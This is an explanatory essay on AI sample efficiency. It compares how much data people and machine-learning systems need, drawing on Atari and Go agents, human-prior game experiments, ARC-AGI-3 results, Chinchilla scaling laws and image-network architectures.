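The essay Byrnes was answering argues instead that the brain probably also learns from some kind of internal model, and that current systems look inefficient partly because they make too little use of one. On this view, an agent that practises in its own simulations of the game is becoming more like a person. One commenter suggested that people might run such simulations unconsciously and much faster than real life. Byrnes replied that he did not find this plausible, and neither offered a measurement.

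All of DreamerV3's information about a particular Atari game comes from its 100,000 real steps, so that is the right measure for someone who has to collect the data. Its 1.5 billion imagined steps add no new information, but they are the better measure of how much practice the learning algorithm needs to turn that information into skill. By that measure, Atari agents still practise far more than the person they are compared with, unless people do a great deal of practice that nobody has yet observed.

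## Whether people really learn from less data

The human player in the Atari comparison practiced each game for only two hours but had decades of other experience. The argument over whether people learn from less data than machines is largely about whether to count that experience.

### Words and games

The most familiar comparison concerns language. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel assumes that a person hears or reads about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million by adulthood. At 16 waking hours a day for 18 years, that rate does give about 210 million. Language models learn from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Patel estimates that the leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, and calls this close to a millionfold difference.

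A million is near the top of that range. According to the essay Byrnes was answering, published on the forum LessWrong, the largest open models were trained on 15 to 40 trillion tokens. That is about 75,000 to 200,000 times a person's 200 million words. A ratio of a million would require 200 trillion tokens.

The LessWrong essay also estimates how much data a child receives through the eyes. Each optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each fibre carries about 10 bits a second. The two eyes see mostly the same scene, so the second adds about 20%. By age 12, after 200 million waking seconds, a child has received about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits. At 4 bits per token, the model's 40 trillion tokens of text hold about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits. By this count, the child has received 15 times as much data as the model.

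Patel converts the same kind of experience into tokens and estimates that a person takes in tens to hundreds of billions by adulthood. If the true figure is 100 billion, the models still train on 150 to 400 times as much. The answer therefore depends heavily on the unit. Counting bits makes models look more efficient relative to people, because most of what the eyes send is repetition, such as an unchanged view of a wall. Byrnes adds that a fair count would include the pictures that leading models train on as well as the text.

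Games are easier to count because a game of Go is the same unit for a person and a program. Wu estimates that KataGo became superhuman after 2.5 million games, 500 times as many as someone who has played 5,000. But someone who has played 5,000 games would be a good amateur, not a professional. Someone who played ten games a day for 15 years would have played about 55,000, which cuts the ratio to about 45. That count leaves out the games by other people that a professional studies.

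The gap is much wider in StarCraft II. A person can become competitive in less than a year, while AlphaStar played for about 13,300 years, according to a calculation in the LessWrong essay based on AlphaStar's published training speed. The outside estimate is much higher, at 60,000 years.

### What people already know about a new game

People always bring prior knowledge to a new video game, and Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much it helps them in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*. The researchers built a game in which the player has to climb ladders, avoid spikes and monsters, pick up a key and open a door. They then changed how the game looked or responded, but kept its underlying structure and the shortest route to the door the same. For each version, they recruited 120 people online, told them only which keys to press, and asked them to finish quickly.

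| Change to the game | Average time to finish (minutes) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8 |
| Whole screen turned on its side, so that things fall sideways | about 3 |
| Ladders work only with a zigzag of key presses | 3.6 |
| Objects appear as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 |
| Empty space has textures like those of platforms and ladders | 4.7 |
| Dangerous things look pleasant and useful things look dangerous | 6.1 |
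| Textured space, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 |
| Plain blocks hidden among many dummy blocks | 7.7 |
| All these visual cues about objects masked together | 20 |

Knowing that distinct objects are worth investigating helped players more than knowing what a key is for. In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When the key and door were both plain blocks, only 42 of 120 did. With every visual cue masked, the average number of deaths rose from 3.3 to 40, and people wandered almost at random. So many gave up that the team raised the payment from $1 to $2.25, and many players said they could finish only by memorising the route.

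To check whether the altered screens were just harder to read, Dubey and colleagues trained a learning agent on a smaller game with similar changes. The agent started with no experience and earned extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. Hiding what the objects were, where they were or which surfaces were usable made no significant difference to the agent. But it needed almost twice as many steps when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because a convolutional network has a built-in tendency to treat similar image patches the same way.

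These cues explain only part of the human advantage. In an early pair of small games, people finished the ordinary version in about 3,000 actions and a version with meaningless textures in about 6,500. The agent took about 4 million for either. The textures reduced the human lead from about 1,300 times to about 600 times. Players of the fully masked game still knew that things fall and that the left arrow moves you left. When the researchers also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they could barely finish the game themselves, although they had played an earlier version hundreds of times. This kind of experiment cannot remove everything an adult knows, so it cannot measure how fast a person would learn from nothing.

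Prior knowledge can also hurt performance. In another small game, 30 people saw a robot and a princess, assumed that the princess was the goal and walked straight to her. A program that moved at random found hidden rewards along the way and collected almost four times as much as the people did.

### An agent with built-in knowledge

The opposite experiment gives a machine some of what people know. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent called EMPA that starts with the ideas of objects, movement, collisions and goals. EMPA learns a game by choosing among possible rulebooks. A rulebook might specify that red blocks chase the player, that touching one is fatal, and that the player wins when no blue blocks remain.

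EMPA scores each rulebook by Bayes' rule:

p(θ | s, a) ∝ p(s | θ, a) × p(θ)

θ is a rulebook, s is everything that has happened on the screen and a is the player's actions. The left side is how probable the rulebook is, given the play so far. On the right, p(s | θ, a) is how well the rulebook predicts what happened, and p(θ) is how probable the rulebook was before play began. EMPA starts by treating all rulebooks as equally likely.

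With ten kinds of object there are over 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible rulebooks, but about 125 yes-or-no answers would be enough to single one out if each ruled out half of those left. EMPA assumes that all objects of a kind behave alike, so if the player dies on touching a red block, that one death is enough to show that red blocks are dangerous. The agent looks for such evidence by planning routes that cause collisions it has not yet seen. It then uses the most probable rulebook to simulate the game and plan how to win.

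Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple games, 20 people to a game. Everything appeared as coloured blocks, so its appearance gave nothing away. Their measure of learning efficiency was

(levels completed / levels in the game) × (levels completed / steps taken)

A player who wins all five levels in 1,000 steps scores 0.005. EMPA scored between a tenth and ten times the human score in 79 of the 90 games, and higher than the human score in about two thirds of them. That range is wide, but a later version of DQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people in 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient in 22. In Bait, a game about pushing boxes into holes, EMPA won all five levels in under 1,000 steps. The DQN-type agent needed 250,000 steps to win the first two and never won the rest.

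None of this is evidence about deep learning, as a commenter on the LessWrong essay objected when somebody cited it there, because EMPA has no neural network. It receives a list of objects and their positions, whereas a network has to find the objects in the pixels. Its rulebooks also use part of the language the games were written in, so the correct rules were almost always among those it could consider. Tsividis and colleagues leave open whether the approach would work in environments that match the agent's assumptions less closely.

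In the experiment, a standard inference method given suitable prior knowledge learned these games about as fast as people do, so human speed at them need not depend on an unusual learning rule. But the team wrote that knowledge by hand, so the experiment did not test how much data a network would need to acquire it.

Knowing a game's rules also lets a player pursue a new goal. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) conjectures that a competent player of the Atari game Frostbite could switch goals with little or no extra practice. A network that has learned only which action tends to raise the score would need retraining.

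### The same pictures for people and networks

A fairer test gives people and networks the same new thing to learn, and gives the network some prior training too. *Comparing supervised learning dynamics* (Huber, Mast and Wichmann, 2024) used three categories of computer-generated objects that nobody had seen before. The objects in each category shared an ancestor shape, so they resembled each other but had no defining feature.

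The training set was 36 images. Each person saw an image for 0.3 seconds, chose a category and learned whether the choice was right. After the 36 images, the person took a test on 51 new ones without feedback. This cycle ran six times, with a new test each time. Six networks trained on the same 36 images. All had already trained on ImageNet, as a rough substitute for a person's visual experience.

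| Learner | Accuracy on training images (%) | Accuracy on new images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 79.0 | 75.4 |
| Three older networks | 92.3 | 74.6 |
| Three newer networks | 96.3 | 83.1 |

Random guessing would score 33%. So the older networks learned about as much from 36 images as people did, and the newer ones learned more.

People and the networks differed in how they learned. Huber and colleagues defined generalisation lag as accuracy on the training images minus accuracy on new ones, averaged over the rounds in which the learner was still improving. The lag was 0.2 percentage points for people and between 4.8 and 25.6 for the networks. People could apply what they learned to new images straight away, while the networks first picked up details of the particular training images. The lag did not stop the newer networks from scoring higher on new images, so it is better evidence of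 how they learn than of how much data they need.

The study had only 12 participants. Huber and colleagues excluded one who scored above chance at the start and four who showed no clear improvement, which probably raised the human average. But they scored each network on its best round and people on their last, and people saw each image too briefly to study it and reason about it.

Other experiments have favoured people. Huber and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Emin Orhan, who found that self-supervised networks would need orders of magnitude more visual data than people to match them at realistic object recognition. The two findings are compatible because Orhan studied how much data it takes to learn to see, while Huber and colleagues studied how much more a network needs to learn three new categories once it can see. Their count of 36 images leaves out the 1.28 million ImageNet images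 used in earlier training.

### What the genome can hold

If a network's earlier training counts as data it used, perhaps a person's evolution should count too. Patel rejects this because the genome is too small. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, of which only 1–2% codes for proteins, while a leading model's weights take up terabytes. The genome is actually smaller than he says, which strengthens his argument. It has about 3 billion letters, and each letter takes 2 bits to record because there are four possibilities, so the whole body is encoded in about 750 megabytes. The brain alone has something like 150 trillion connections, so evolution cannot have passed down the strength of each one.

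But useful prior knowledge can be compact. EMPA's notions of objects and collisions fit easily into an ordinary computer program, and Tsividis and colleagues suggest that building in such abilities could make learning a thousand times more efficient. Genes could also specify what a brain finds rewarding. Curiosity is the best-supported example in the LessWrong essay, because a reward for novelty helped Agent57 play Atari games. Patel himself thinks evolution may have found good settings and training objectives for the brain, though not its weights. Byrnes doubts that rewards account for much of the gap and expects the explanation to be a better learning algorithm.

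People also acquire much of their prior knowledge after birth, so the genome does not need to store it. In the infant research summarised by Dubey and colleagues, babies expect objects to move as connected wholes at about two months, group things by similarity at three to five months, and can tell a safe step from a cliff only at about 18 months.

The genome argument rules out the idea that people are born with the equivalent of a trained language model. That leaves a mixture of compact built-in structure and a great deal of early learning. If the structure accounts for most of people's sample efficiency, Patel and Byrnes are largely right that people have something current networks lack, whether or not it is called an algorithm.

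### People who cannot see or hear

Patel and Byrnes both argue that early learning doesn't depend on the large amount of data from the senses, because people born blind are as intelligent as anyone else, except where sight itself matters. Byrnes says the same of people who are both deaf and blind. He recalls, without having checked, that vision supplies over 99% of the data reaching the brain, and vision and hearing together over 99.5%.

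This is a good argument against explaining human intelligence by the volume of visual data, but it is weaker support for the millionfold gap. If a blind child receives only 1% of the data earlier estimated for vision, that still comes to about 2.4 × 10¹³ bits by age 12, roughly a seventh of the information in 40 trillion tokens of text. The LessWrong essay's guess is that the other senses add about as much data as vision does, in which case a blind child would receive far more than 1%. Nobody in the exchange had a measurement that would settle the question, and a bit from the skin may be much less useful than a bit of text for learning to reason.

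Patel also argues that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. He gives no figure for them, and a deaf child with signing parents sees language all day.

A different answer is that people choose their data. One commenter on the essay pointed out that people can look for the information they lack and get feedback on their own mistakes, whereas a language model spends most of its training on text that others wrote for other purposes. A blind child can pick up an unfamiliar object, turn it over and ask what it is. If this explains the difference, people can learn a lot from a small amount of well-chosen experience, and developers could try to get models to do the same. The commenter thinks developers have already begun to do this by having models learn more from their own attempts.

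### New skills for trained models

Patel's best argument compares how educated adults and trained models learn new skills, leaving aside childhood and evolution. Even if training on trillions of tokens only brings a model level with an educated adult, the adult can then learn another programming language without a hundred professors, while developers still hire large numbers of experts to teach the model each new skill. A student might do a textbook problem once or twice, while a common training method has the model attempt each problem hundreds or thousands of times.

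The reply in the LessWrong essay is that trained models also learn from a prompt, the text a user gives them. A model can often use a new notation after seeing one example, and it can call unfamiliar software's functions correctly after reading the manual. The model's weights do not change, but the text alters the intermediate results that pass from layer to layer, which is enough to produce the new behaviour.

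Of these two kinds of learning, only training is expensive. It writes a skill into the weights, so the model can use it in every later session. What a model learns within a prompt is lost when the session ends, unless someone saves notes for the next one. People get lasting skill from a few examples, so Patel's point still holds for skills that a model has to keep. Within a single session, the gap between people and models may be small or absent, but the new notation and software may also closely resemble things in the training data. Testing this possibility requires tasks that no developer could have prepared for.

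### Paying for skill and measuring speed

François Chollet, a machine-learning researcher, made the case for such tests in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that a developer with unlimited training data, or unlimited freedom to build in knowledge, can make a system highly skilled at any number of tasks even if it can barely generalise, so a high score is weak evidence of intelligence. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, accounting for what it already knew, how much experience it had and how far the new tasks differ from the old.

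Chollet accepts much of the claim about training cost, because he assumes that developers can produce skill by supplying data. He objects only to calling skill gained this way intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) questions his definition of intelligence. It accepts fast learning as a sign of intelligence but doubts that this is all people ordinarily mean by the word.

Chollet's first test, ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a hidden rule. The best models now score 98.5%. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, suggests that some of this skill came from training on huge numbers of similar puzzles. It cites Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which used the puzzles' usual colour code (3 for green, 6 for magenta) without being given it.

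### Counting actions in ARC-AGI-3

The foundation's newest test uses small games instead of fixed puzzles. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and gets no instructions, so it has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar pictures. Most are private, which makes them hard to train on.

A sample here is one action, such as a key press or a click that affects the game. For each level, the score is

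(h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

where a is the number of actions the model used and h is the human baseline. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more because they combine what the earlier ones taught.

Ten members of the public played each game at a test centre, having never seen it before. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. The foundation says that people can solve every game, but it means that at least two of the ten did, so a typical person may not be able to.

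When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. The following scores are on private games:

| Model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard set-up | September 2026 | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's set-up | September 2026 | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026 | 99.1% |
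| GPT-6.2 | November 2026 | 100.0% |

ARC Prize lists the November scores without the set-up used to get them. In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes, while OpenAI's also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that early coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, when the like-for-like figure was 62.7%. The like-for-like figure is the right one for comparing models, but OpenAI's set-up seems at least as fair for comparing models with people, since human players also remember what they were thinking a moment ago.

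In that set-up, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing far more actions than people, even in games they could solve. It also found that Astra's notes described each game in a compact code of objects, positions and rules. These notes resemble EMPA's rulebooks, but nobody had given Astra the language it wrote them in.

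Some of the lead may come from how the test works. The human players earned $5 for each game they solved and nothing extra for using fewer moves, so they had little reason to think hard before pressing a key. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that the scoring excludes computation inside the model, which can work through many possible moves for each one it makes. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $18,800 for 55 games, or $342 a game, compared with about $13 for each game a person attempted. ARC Prize itself stresses that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world.

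Even so, these results are hard to reconcile with the view that trained networks always need far more examples than people do. A model learned from fewer actions than people did in games that were new to both. Its prior knowledge came from training on a vast amount of data, and its developer could have included practice on imitation games, which the foundation had warned about before the test began. The scores measure how many extra samples a new task needs after this training, and for small games that number is now very low.

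### Learning Go from 1,000 games

Specialised game programs still seem to need far more data than people, but hardly anyone has tried to make one learn Go or chess from 1,000 games. Self-play is so cheap that the effort isn't worthwhile. Braun's whole chess run cost $43.20, so a method that needed only 1,000 games could have saved at most that much. Game-playing networks are also far smaller than language models, and smaller still than brains, and larger networks tend to need less data.

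When researchers have tried to use fewer samples, as with the Atari agents and Ataraxos, they have often needed far fewer. Neither case shows that a network could become a strong Go player in 1,000 games. But the millions of games used to train AlphaZero are weak evidence that a network could not, because that number reflects how easy the games were to generate as well as how many were needed. This explanation does not apply where samples are expensive, as they are for self-driving cars.

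## How network size and design change the data needed

A larger network usually needs fewer samples to reach a given level of performance. The best measurements come from language models, because developers have trained hundreds of them at different sizes on different amounts of text. A language model's loss is the average of −log p over a text, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. A model that always assigned the right token a probability of one in ten would have a loss of 2.3.

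### A formula for size and data

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion weights. They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a network's loss from its size and its amount of training data:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the loss on new text.
- N is the number of weights, also called parameters.
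- D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data, since nobody can predict text perfectly.
- A, B, a and b are constants that fit the formula to the measurements.

The second term is the loss due to the network's limited size, and the third is the loss due to limited data. Because the formula adds them, a larger network does not reduce the third.

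Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade size against data. Making the network 1% larger means using about 1% less text. The size term then falls by about a% and the data term rises by about b%. At the best split these changes cancel out, which gives

a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

A model at this point is compute-optimal. The team tested the idea with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many weights but was trained on less than a quarter as much text. Training each model took about the same amount of computing.

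### What an infinitely large network would save

Now suppose that computing is free and text is scarce. At the best split, the size term is b/a times the data term, so together they come to (1 + b/a) × B/D^b. An infinitely large network has no size term. It can reach the same loss with a smaller amount of text, D′, such that

B/D′^b = (1 + b/a) × B/D^b

and therefore

D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b)

Hoffmann and colleagues found that a was about 0.339 and b about 0.285, which gives an 8.5-fold saving. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) recovered the data points from a published figure and showed that the original constants fitted them poorly. Their corrected values, 0.348 for a and 0.366 for b, give a 7.1-fold saving.

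The same algebra gives the text needed by networks of other sizes to match a compute-optimal one:

| Size of the network | Text needed, original constants | Text needed, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 12 times | 18 times |
| One half | 2.4 times | 2.5 times |
| Compute-optimal | 1 | 1 |
| 10 times larger | 1/3.7 | 1/3.5 |
| 100 times larger | 1/6.0 | 1/5.3 |
| Infinite | 1/8.5 | 1/7.1 |

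Making the network a hundred times larger achieves most of the reduction in data that an infinitely large network would. Shrinking the network has a much larger effect on the data needed. With the corrected constants, a network less than about a seventh of the compute-optimal size can never reach the same loss, however much text it trains on. If other tasks follow similar formulas, a network that has to fit inside a car or answer within milliseconds may hit a limit that no amount of training can remove.

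In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel uses the infinite case to answer people who think larger models will eventually learn as efficiently as humans. He estimates that the brain has 100 trillion connections and the leading models have roughly 5 trillion weights, a ratio of 20. By the formula, a twentyfold increase in size would cut the text needed by a factor of 4 to 5. Even the infinite case, a reduction he rounds to tenfold, is far short of the thousandfold to millionfold advantage he thinks people have, so he puts people on a different curve.

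According to the formula, an infinitely large network trained on a person's 200 million words would only match a compute-optimal network trained on 1.4 to 1.7 billion tokens. GPT-3, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, was trained on 300 billion tokens.

### Training on scarce text

The constants describe one way of training, in which a model processes nearly all of its text only once. That makes sense when text is plentiful and computing is expensive. A developer with little text and cheap computing would train differently, and several groups have measured how much this helps.

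The simplest change is to go over the same text again. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, estimated how much fresh text a repeated text is worth:

D_effective = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

U is the amount of different text, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a constant of about 15.4. Four passes are worth about 3.7 times as much text as one, so early repeats are almost as good as new text. An unlimited number of passes would be worth 16.4 times as much as one, but in practice a model trained for enough passes memorises its text and gets worse at predicting other text.

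Konwoo Kim and colleagues (2025) looked for ways around this in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. They limited the training data to 200 million tokens, about as many as the words in Patel's estimate for a person, but set no limit on computing. Their most useful change was to strengthen weight decay, a penalty on large weights like the last term of AlphaZero's loss. The best setting was 30 times the usual one. With the usual penalty, increasing the network's size eventually made results worse on so little text, but with the stronger penalty, results kept improving as networks grew.

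The team also trained several networks from different random starting weights and averaged their predictions, which is called ensembling. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of networks of unlimited size, they estimated that the full recipe needed 5.17 times less text than the ordinary one. Part of this reduction came from increasing network size, which didn't help the ordinary recipe because its larger networks overfitted. A single network an eighth of the ensemble's size, trained to imitate it, kept 83% of the benefit of ensembling.

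In 2026, the research group Q Labs went further in an open competition called NanoGPT Slowrun, with an ensemble of networks that learned as much from 100 million tokens as a standard model learns from a billion. Together, the networks had 18 billion weights, or 180 per token of text, while Chinchilla had one for every 20 tokens.

Changing what the model has to predict can also reduce the data it needs. An ordinary language model predicts the next token, so a second pass over the same text repeats the same prediction problems. A diffusion language model predicts tokens hidden at random, and each pass hides different ones. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Mihir Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) found that diffusion models could usefully train on the same text about 100 times, compared with about four for ordinary models, though they need much more computation to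 do so.

A developer can also generate extra training data. Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write new documents related to those already in its collection, a method they call synthetic bootstrapped pretraining. With no new sources, this gave up to about 60% of the improvement on question answering that 20 times as much real text would have given. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 160 million tokens of wordless patterns that evolve on a grid by hidden rules, before training it on ordinary text. The network then learned the text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as it would have without this step. Starting with these patterns also worked better than starting with ten times as much web text, presumably because predicting them requires working out the rule from what came before.

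These results show that the curve can shift, so the Chinchilla constants don't prove that present methods can't be made to need less data. But most of the experiments used small amounts of text, and nobody has shown that their savings multiply when the methods are combined. A tenfold saving would do little to close a gap of 75,000 to 200,000 times, the range for words alone. It would matter much more if a person's other experience amounts to 100 billion tokens, which would reduce the gap to 150 to 400 times.

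People are also hard to place on the curve because the calculation compares networks at equal loss, and people are poor at predicting the next token. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues (2022) found in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* that people did worse than even a small version of GPT-3. A person who can write a legal brief may have a higher loss than a model that cannot. Patel is right that size alone doesn't explain human sample efficiency under this formula, but the formula measures next-token prediction, a skill that people never acquired.

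### The brain as a very large network

Some researchers still think that the brain's size explains much of the difference in sample efficiency. A person doesn't live long enough to collect trillions of words, but evolution could add connections as long as the body got more food to support them. Evolution would therefore have favoured a very large network trained on little data, which would be poor value for a company paying for computing.

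A network large enough to memorise its training examples can still do well on new ones. *Deep Double Descent* (Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues, 2019) showed that as a network is enlarged, its error on new examples can rise around the size at which it is just able to fit all its training examples, then fall again as it grows further. Very large networks can fit their data in many ways, and training often finds one that also works on new examples.

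*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024) proposes training an enormous network on a small, varied, carefully chosen dataset, with unusually large updates to the weights. The large updates would push the network out of solutions that depend on memorised details until it reached one that generalises well. It would perform badly for most of its training and remember few individual facts, rather like a child. The essay proposes testing this with models of several trillion weights, trained for relatively few steps, but its own confidence rating is "unlikely".

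The same essay gives some reasons to think that size matters more than a special learning rule. The human brain resembles a scaled-up primate brain, and the learning rules neuroscientists have proposed for it do no better in artificial networks than the standard method. But the essay also mentions that ravens and parrots manage impressive feats with small brains, and that children who lose half of their brain early in life can develop surprisingly well. If the number of connections were the main cause of sample efficiency, losing half the brain ought to be more damaging.

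Byrnes finds the large-network explanation coherent, since it would account for both why people learn from little data and why AI has not yet matched them, but he thinks it is wrong. People keep learning throughout their lives, and they plan with an internal model of the world. He argues that they also lack what he calls true imitative learning, in which training adjusts a model's weights directly to reproduce someone else's output, and that the cortex's circuits look nothing like a transformer's layers. He guesses that a single gaming GPU could train and run a system with human-level intelligence if someone found the right algorithm.

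That guess is at least as speculative as the theory he rejects. None of his objections shows how much data a very large network would need, and the differences he lists might matter more for other abilities than for sample efficiency. But the Chinchilla formula doesn't support the large-network theory either, because it implies that making a network larger can cut the data needed by a factor of at most about 7 or 8.5. The theory requires a training method that lets larger networks learn from much less data than that, and nobody has demonstrated one at the scale of the brain.

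### OpenAI's falling loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of its base models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on a sample of the company's own code that the models had not trained on. A base model has learned to predict text but has had no later training, such as reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a recent model that began to solve open problems in mathematics.

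Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures, leaving out one internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. A scaling law with fixed constants predicts diminishing returns, so the acceleration means that OpenAI's resources grew much faster than before, its methods improved, or both.

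Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of this came from a fall in the data needed. The company gave no figures for the size of each model or the amount of text it trained on, and increasing either would lower the loss. So would including more code like the test sample in the training text.

Even rough inferences are unreliable because the value of E is unknown. Suppose that a and b are both 0.36 and a developer wants to reduce the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 without changing its methods. If E is 0.50, the part of the loss that training can remove has to fall from 0.41 to 0.26, which takes about 3.5 times as many weights and as much text. If E is 0.65, that part has to fall from 0.26 to 0.11, which takes about 11 times as much of each. These values of E are invented, and OpenAI says it does not know the real one.

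The company attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and computing, and to a lesser extent to automated research. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a similar explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up its base models for two years, then applied two years of research and a backlog of computing power within a few months. This fits the record in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, where GPT-5.2 has barely better perplexity than GPT-4 despite coming out almost three years later. If gw is right, the recent rapid progress partly makes up for the earlier lack of it, and extrapolating from it would be a mistake.

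The measurement itself is also in doubt. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* mentions that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o in 2024. This could affect comparisons with older models, but it can't explain a bend in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the bend may be an artefact, and OpenAI has only a small amount of test data. Microsoft has since reported a loss of 0.819 for one of its own models on the same test, using the same tokens. A second company can evidently reach this range, but Microsoft's figure doesn't show how either company did so.

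Loss is also a poor guide to the skills that a model acquires later. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that it leaves out reinforcement learning entirely. Jared Kaplan is the chief science officer of Anthropic, which published its own loss record in reply to OpenAI's. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a news report on his post, gives the figures he used for several OpenAI models:

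| Model | Loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three have almost the same loss but very different abilities, and GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but not the highest score. Developers produced much of this difference by training the models to reason through problems with checkable answers. That training requires additional samples, and a base model's loss does not indicate how many.

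### Why convolution saves images

Size is only one property of a network. Its architecture also affects how many samples it needs, as image classification shows most clearly.

A layer that produces one number for each pixel of a 100 by 100 black-and-white picture has 10,000 outputs. If the layer is fully connected, every output depends on every pixel, so the layer has 100 million weights. If each output depends only on the surrounding patch of 3 by 3 pixels, the layer has 90,000 weights, ignoring the edges. A convolutional layer also uses the same weights at every position, so one filter has only nine.

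Because the weights are shared, a network that learns to detect a cat's ear in the top left corner can also detect one in the bottom right, even if it has never seen an ear there. A fully connected network has to learn to detect ears separately in each position, which takes many more pictures. The small patches also reduce the data needed, because edges, corners and textures consist of neighbouring pixels, and the network doesn't have to learn that distant pixels are mostly irrelevant to them.

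Preferences like these are an inductive bias, a tendency towards some solutions over others that fit the same samples. A fully connected network could compute everything a convolutional one does if most of its weights were zero and the rest were copies of the same few values. But without enough pictures, training does not push the weights towards that arrangement.

Zhiyuan Li, Yi Zhang and Sanjeev Arora proved in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (2020) that a convolutional network can need far fewer samples than a fully connected one. Each input in their task is a list of 2d random numbers. The label is 1 if the squares of the first d numbers add up to more than the squares of the last d, and −1 otherwise. A simple convolutional network can learn this from a number of samples that doesn't grow with d, while a fully connected network trained by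 ordinary gradient descent needs a number that grows at least in proportion to d². When the inputs are ten times as long, the fully connected network needs about a hundred times as many samples.

The proof uses the fact that a fully connected network learns equally well if someone rotates all the inputs, mixing each number with all the others. This is because its starting weights are random in every direction. If it can learn the task, it must therefore be able to learn every rotated version too. The number of versions that differ appreciably grows exponentially with d², and each label supplies at most one bit of information, so finding the right version takes roughly d² labels. The convolutional network's design keeps the numbers separate from the start, so it doesn't need labels to rule out the rotated versions.

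Real photographs are very different from lists of random numbers, and the result depends on how training initializes and updates the weights. Still, it shows that a change in architecture alone can make a practical sample requirement impractically large.

### When more images replace the design

Vision transformers give up most of the built-in assumptions of convolution. They cut a picture into patches and let every patch influence every other from the first layer. Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, trained the same large transformer on three collections of labelled images and then tuned it on ImageNet:

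| Images in the first stage of training | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| 1.3 million | 76.5% |
| 14 million | 85.2% |
| 300 million | 87.1% |

On the smallest dataset, convolutional networks did best, and a smaller transformer outperformed a larger one. On the largest dataset, the order changed. The biggest transformer reached 88.6% accuracy, compared with 87.5% for a leading convolutional network, and used about a quarter as much computing to train.

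But the transformer's need for images was partly due to the training procedure. In *Training data-efficient image transformers*, Hugo Touvron and colleagues (2020) trained a standard vision transformer on only ImageNet's 1.3 million images, which they varied heavily by cropping, recolouring and blending. It reached 83.1% accuracy, compared with the 77.9% Dosovitskiy's team got from the same design and images. A network trained on altered copies learns that a shifted or recoloured cat is still a cat. Part of that knowledge is already built into a convolutional network's structure, but the transformer's developers had to supply it, and they did so with more computing instead of new photographs.

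A rotated or reflected Go position is equivalent to the original, so DeepMind turned each of AlphaGo Zero's training positions into eight. It didn't do this for AlphaZero, which also played chess and shogi, because those games don't have the same symmetries.

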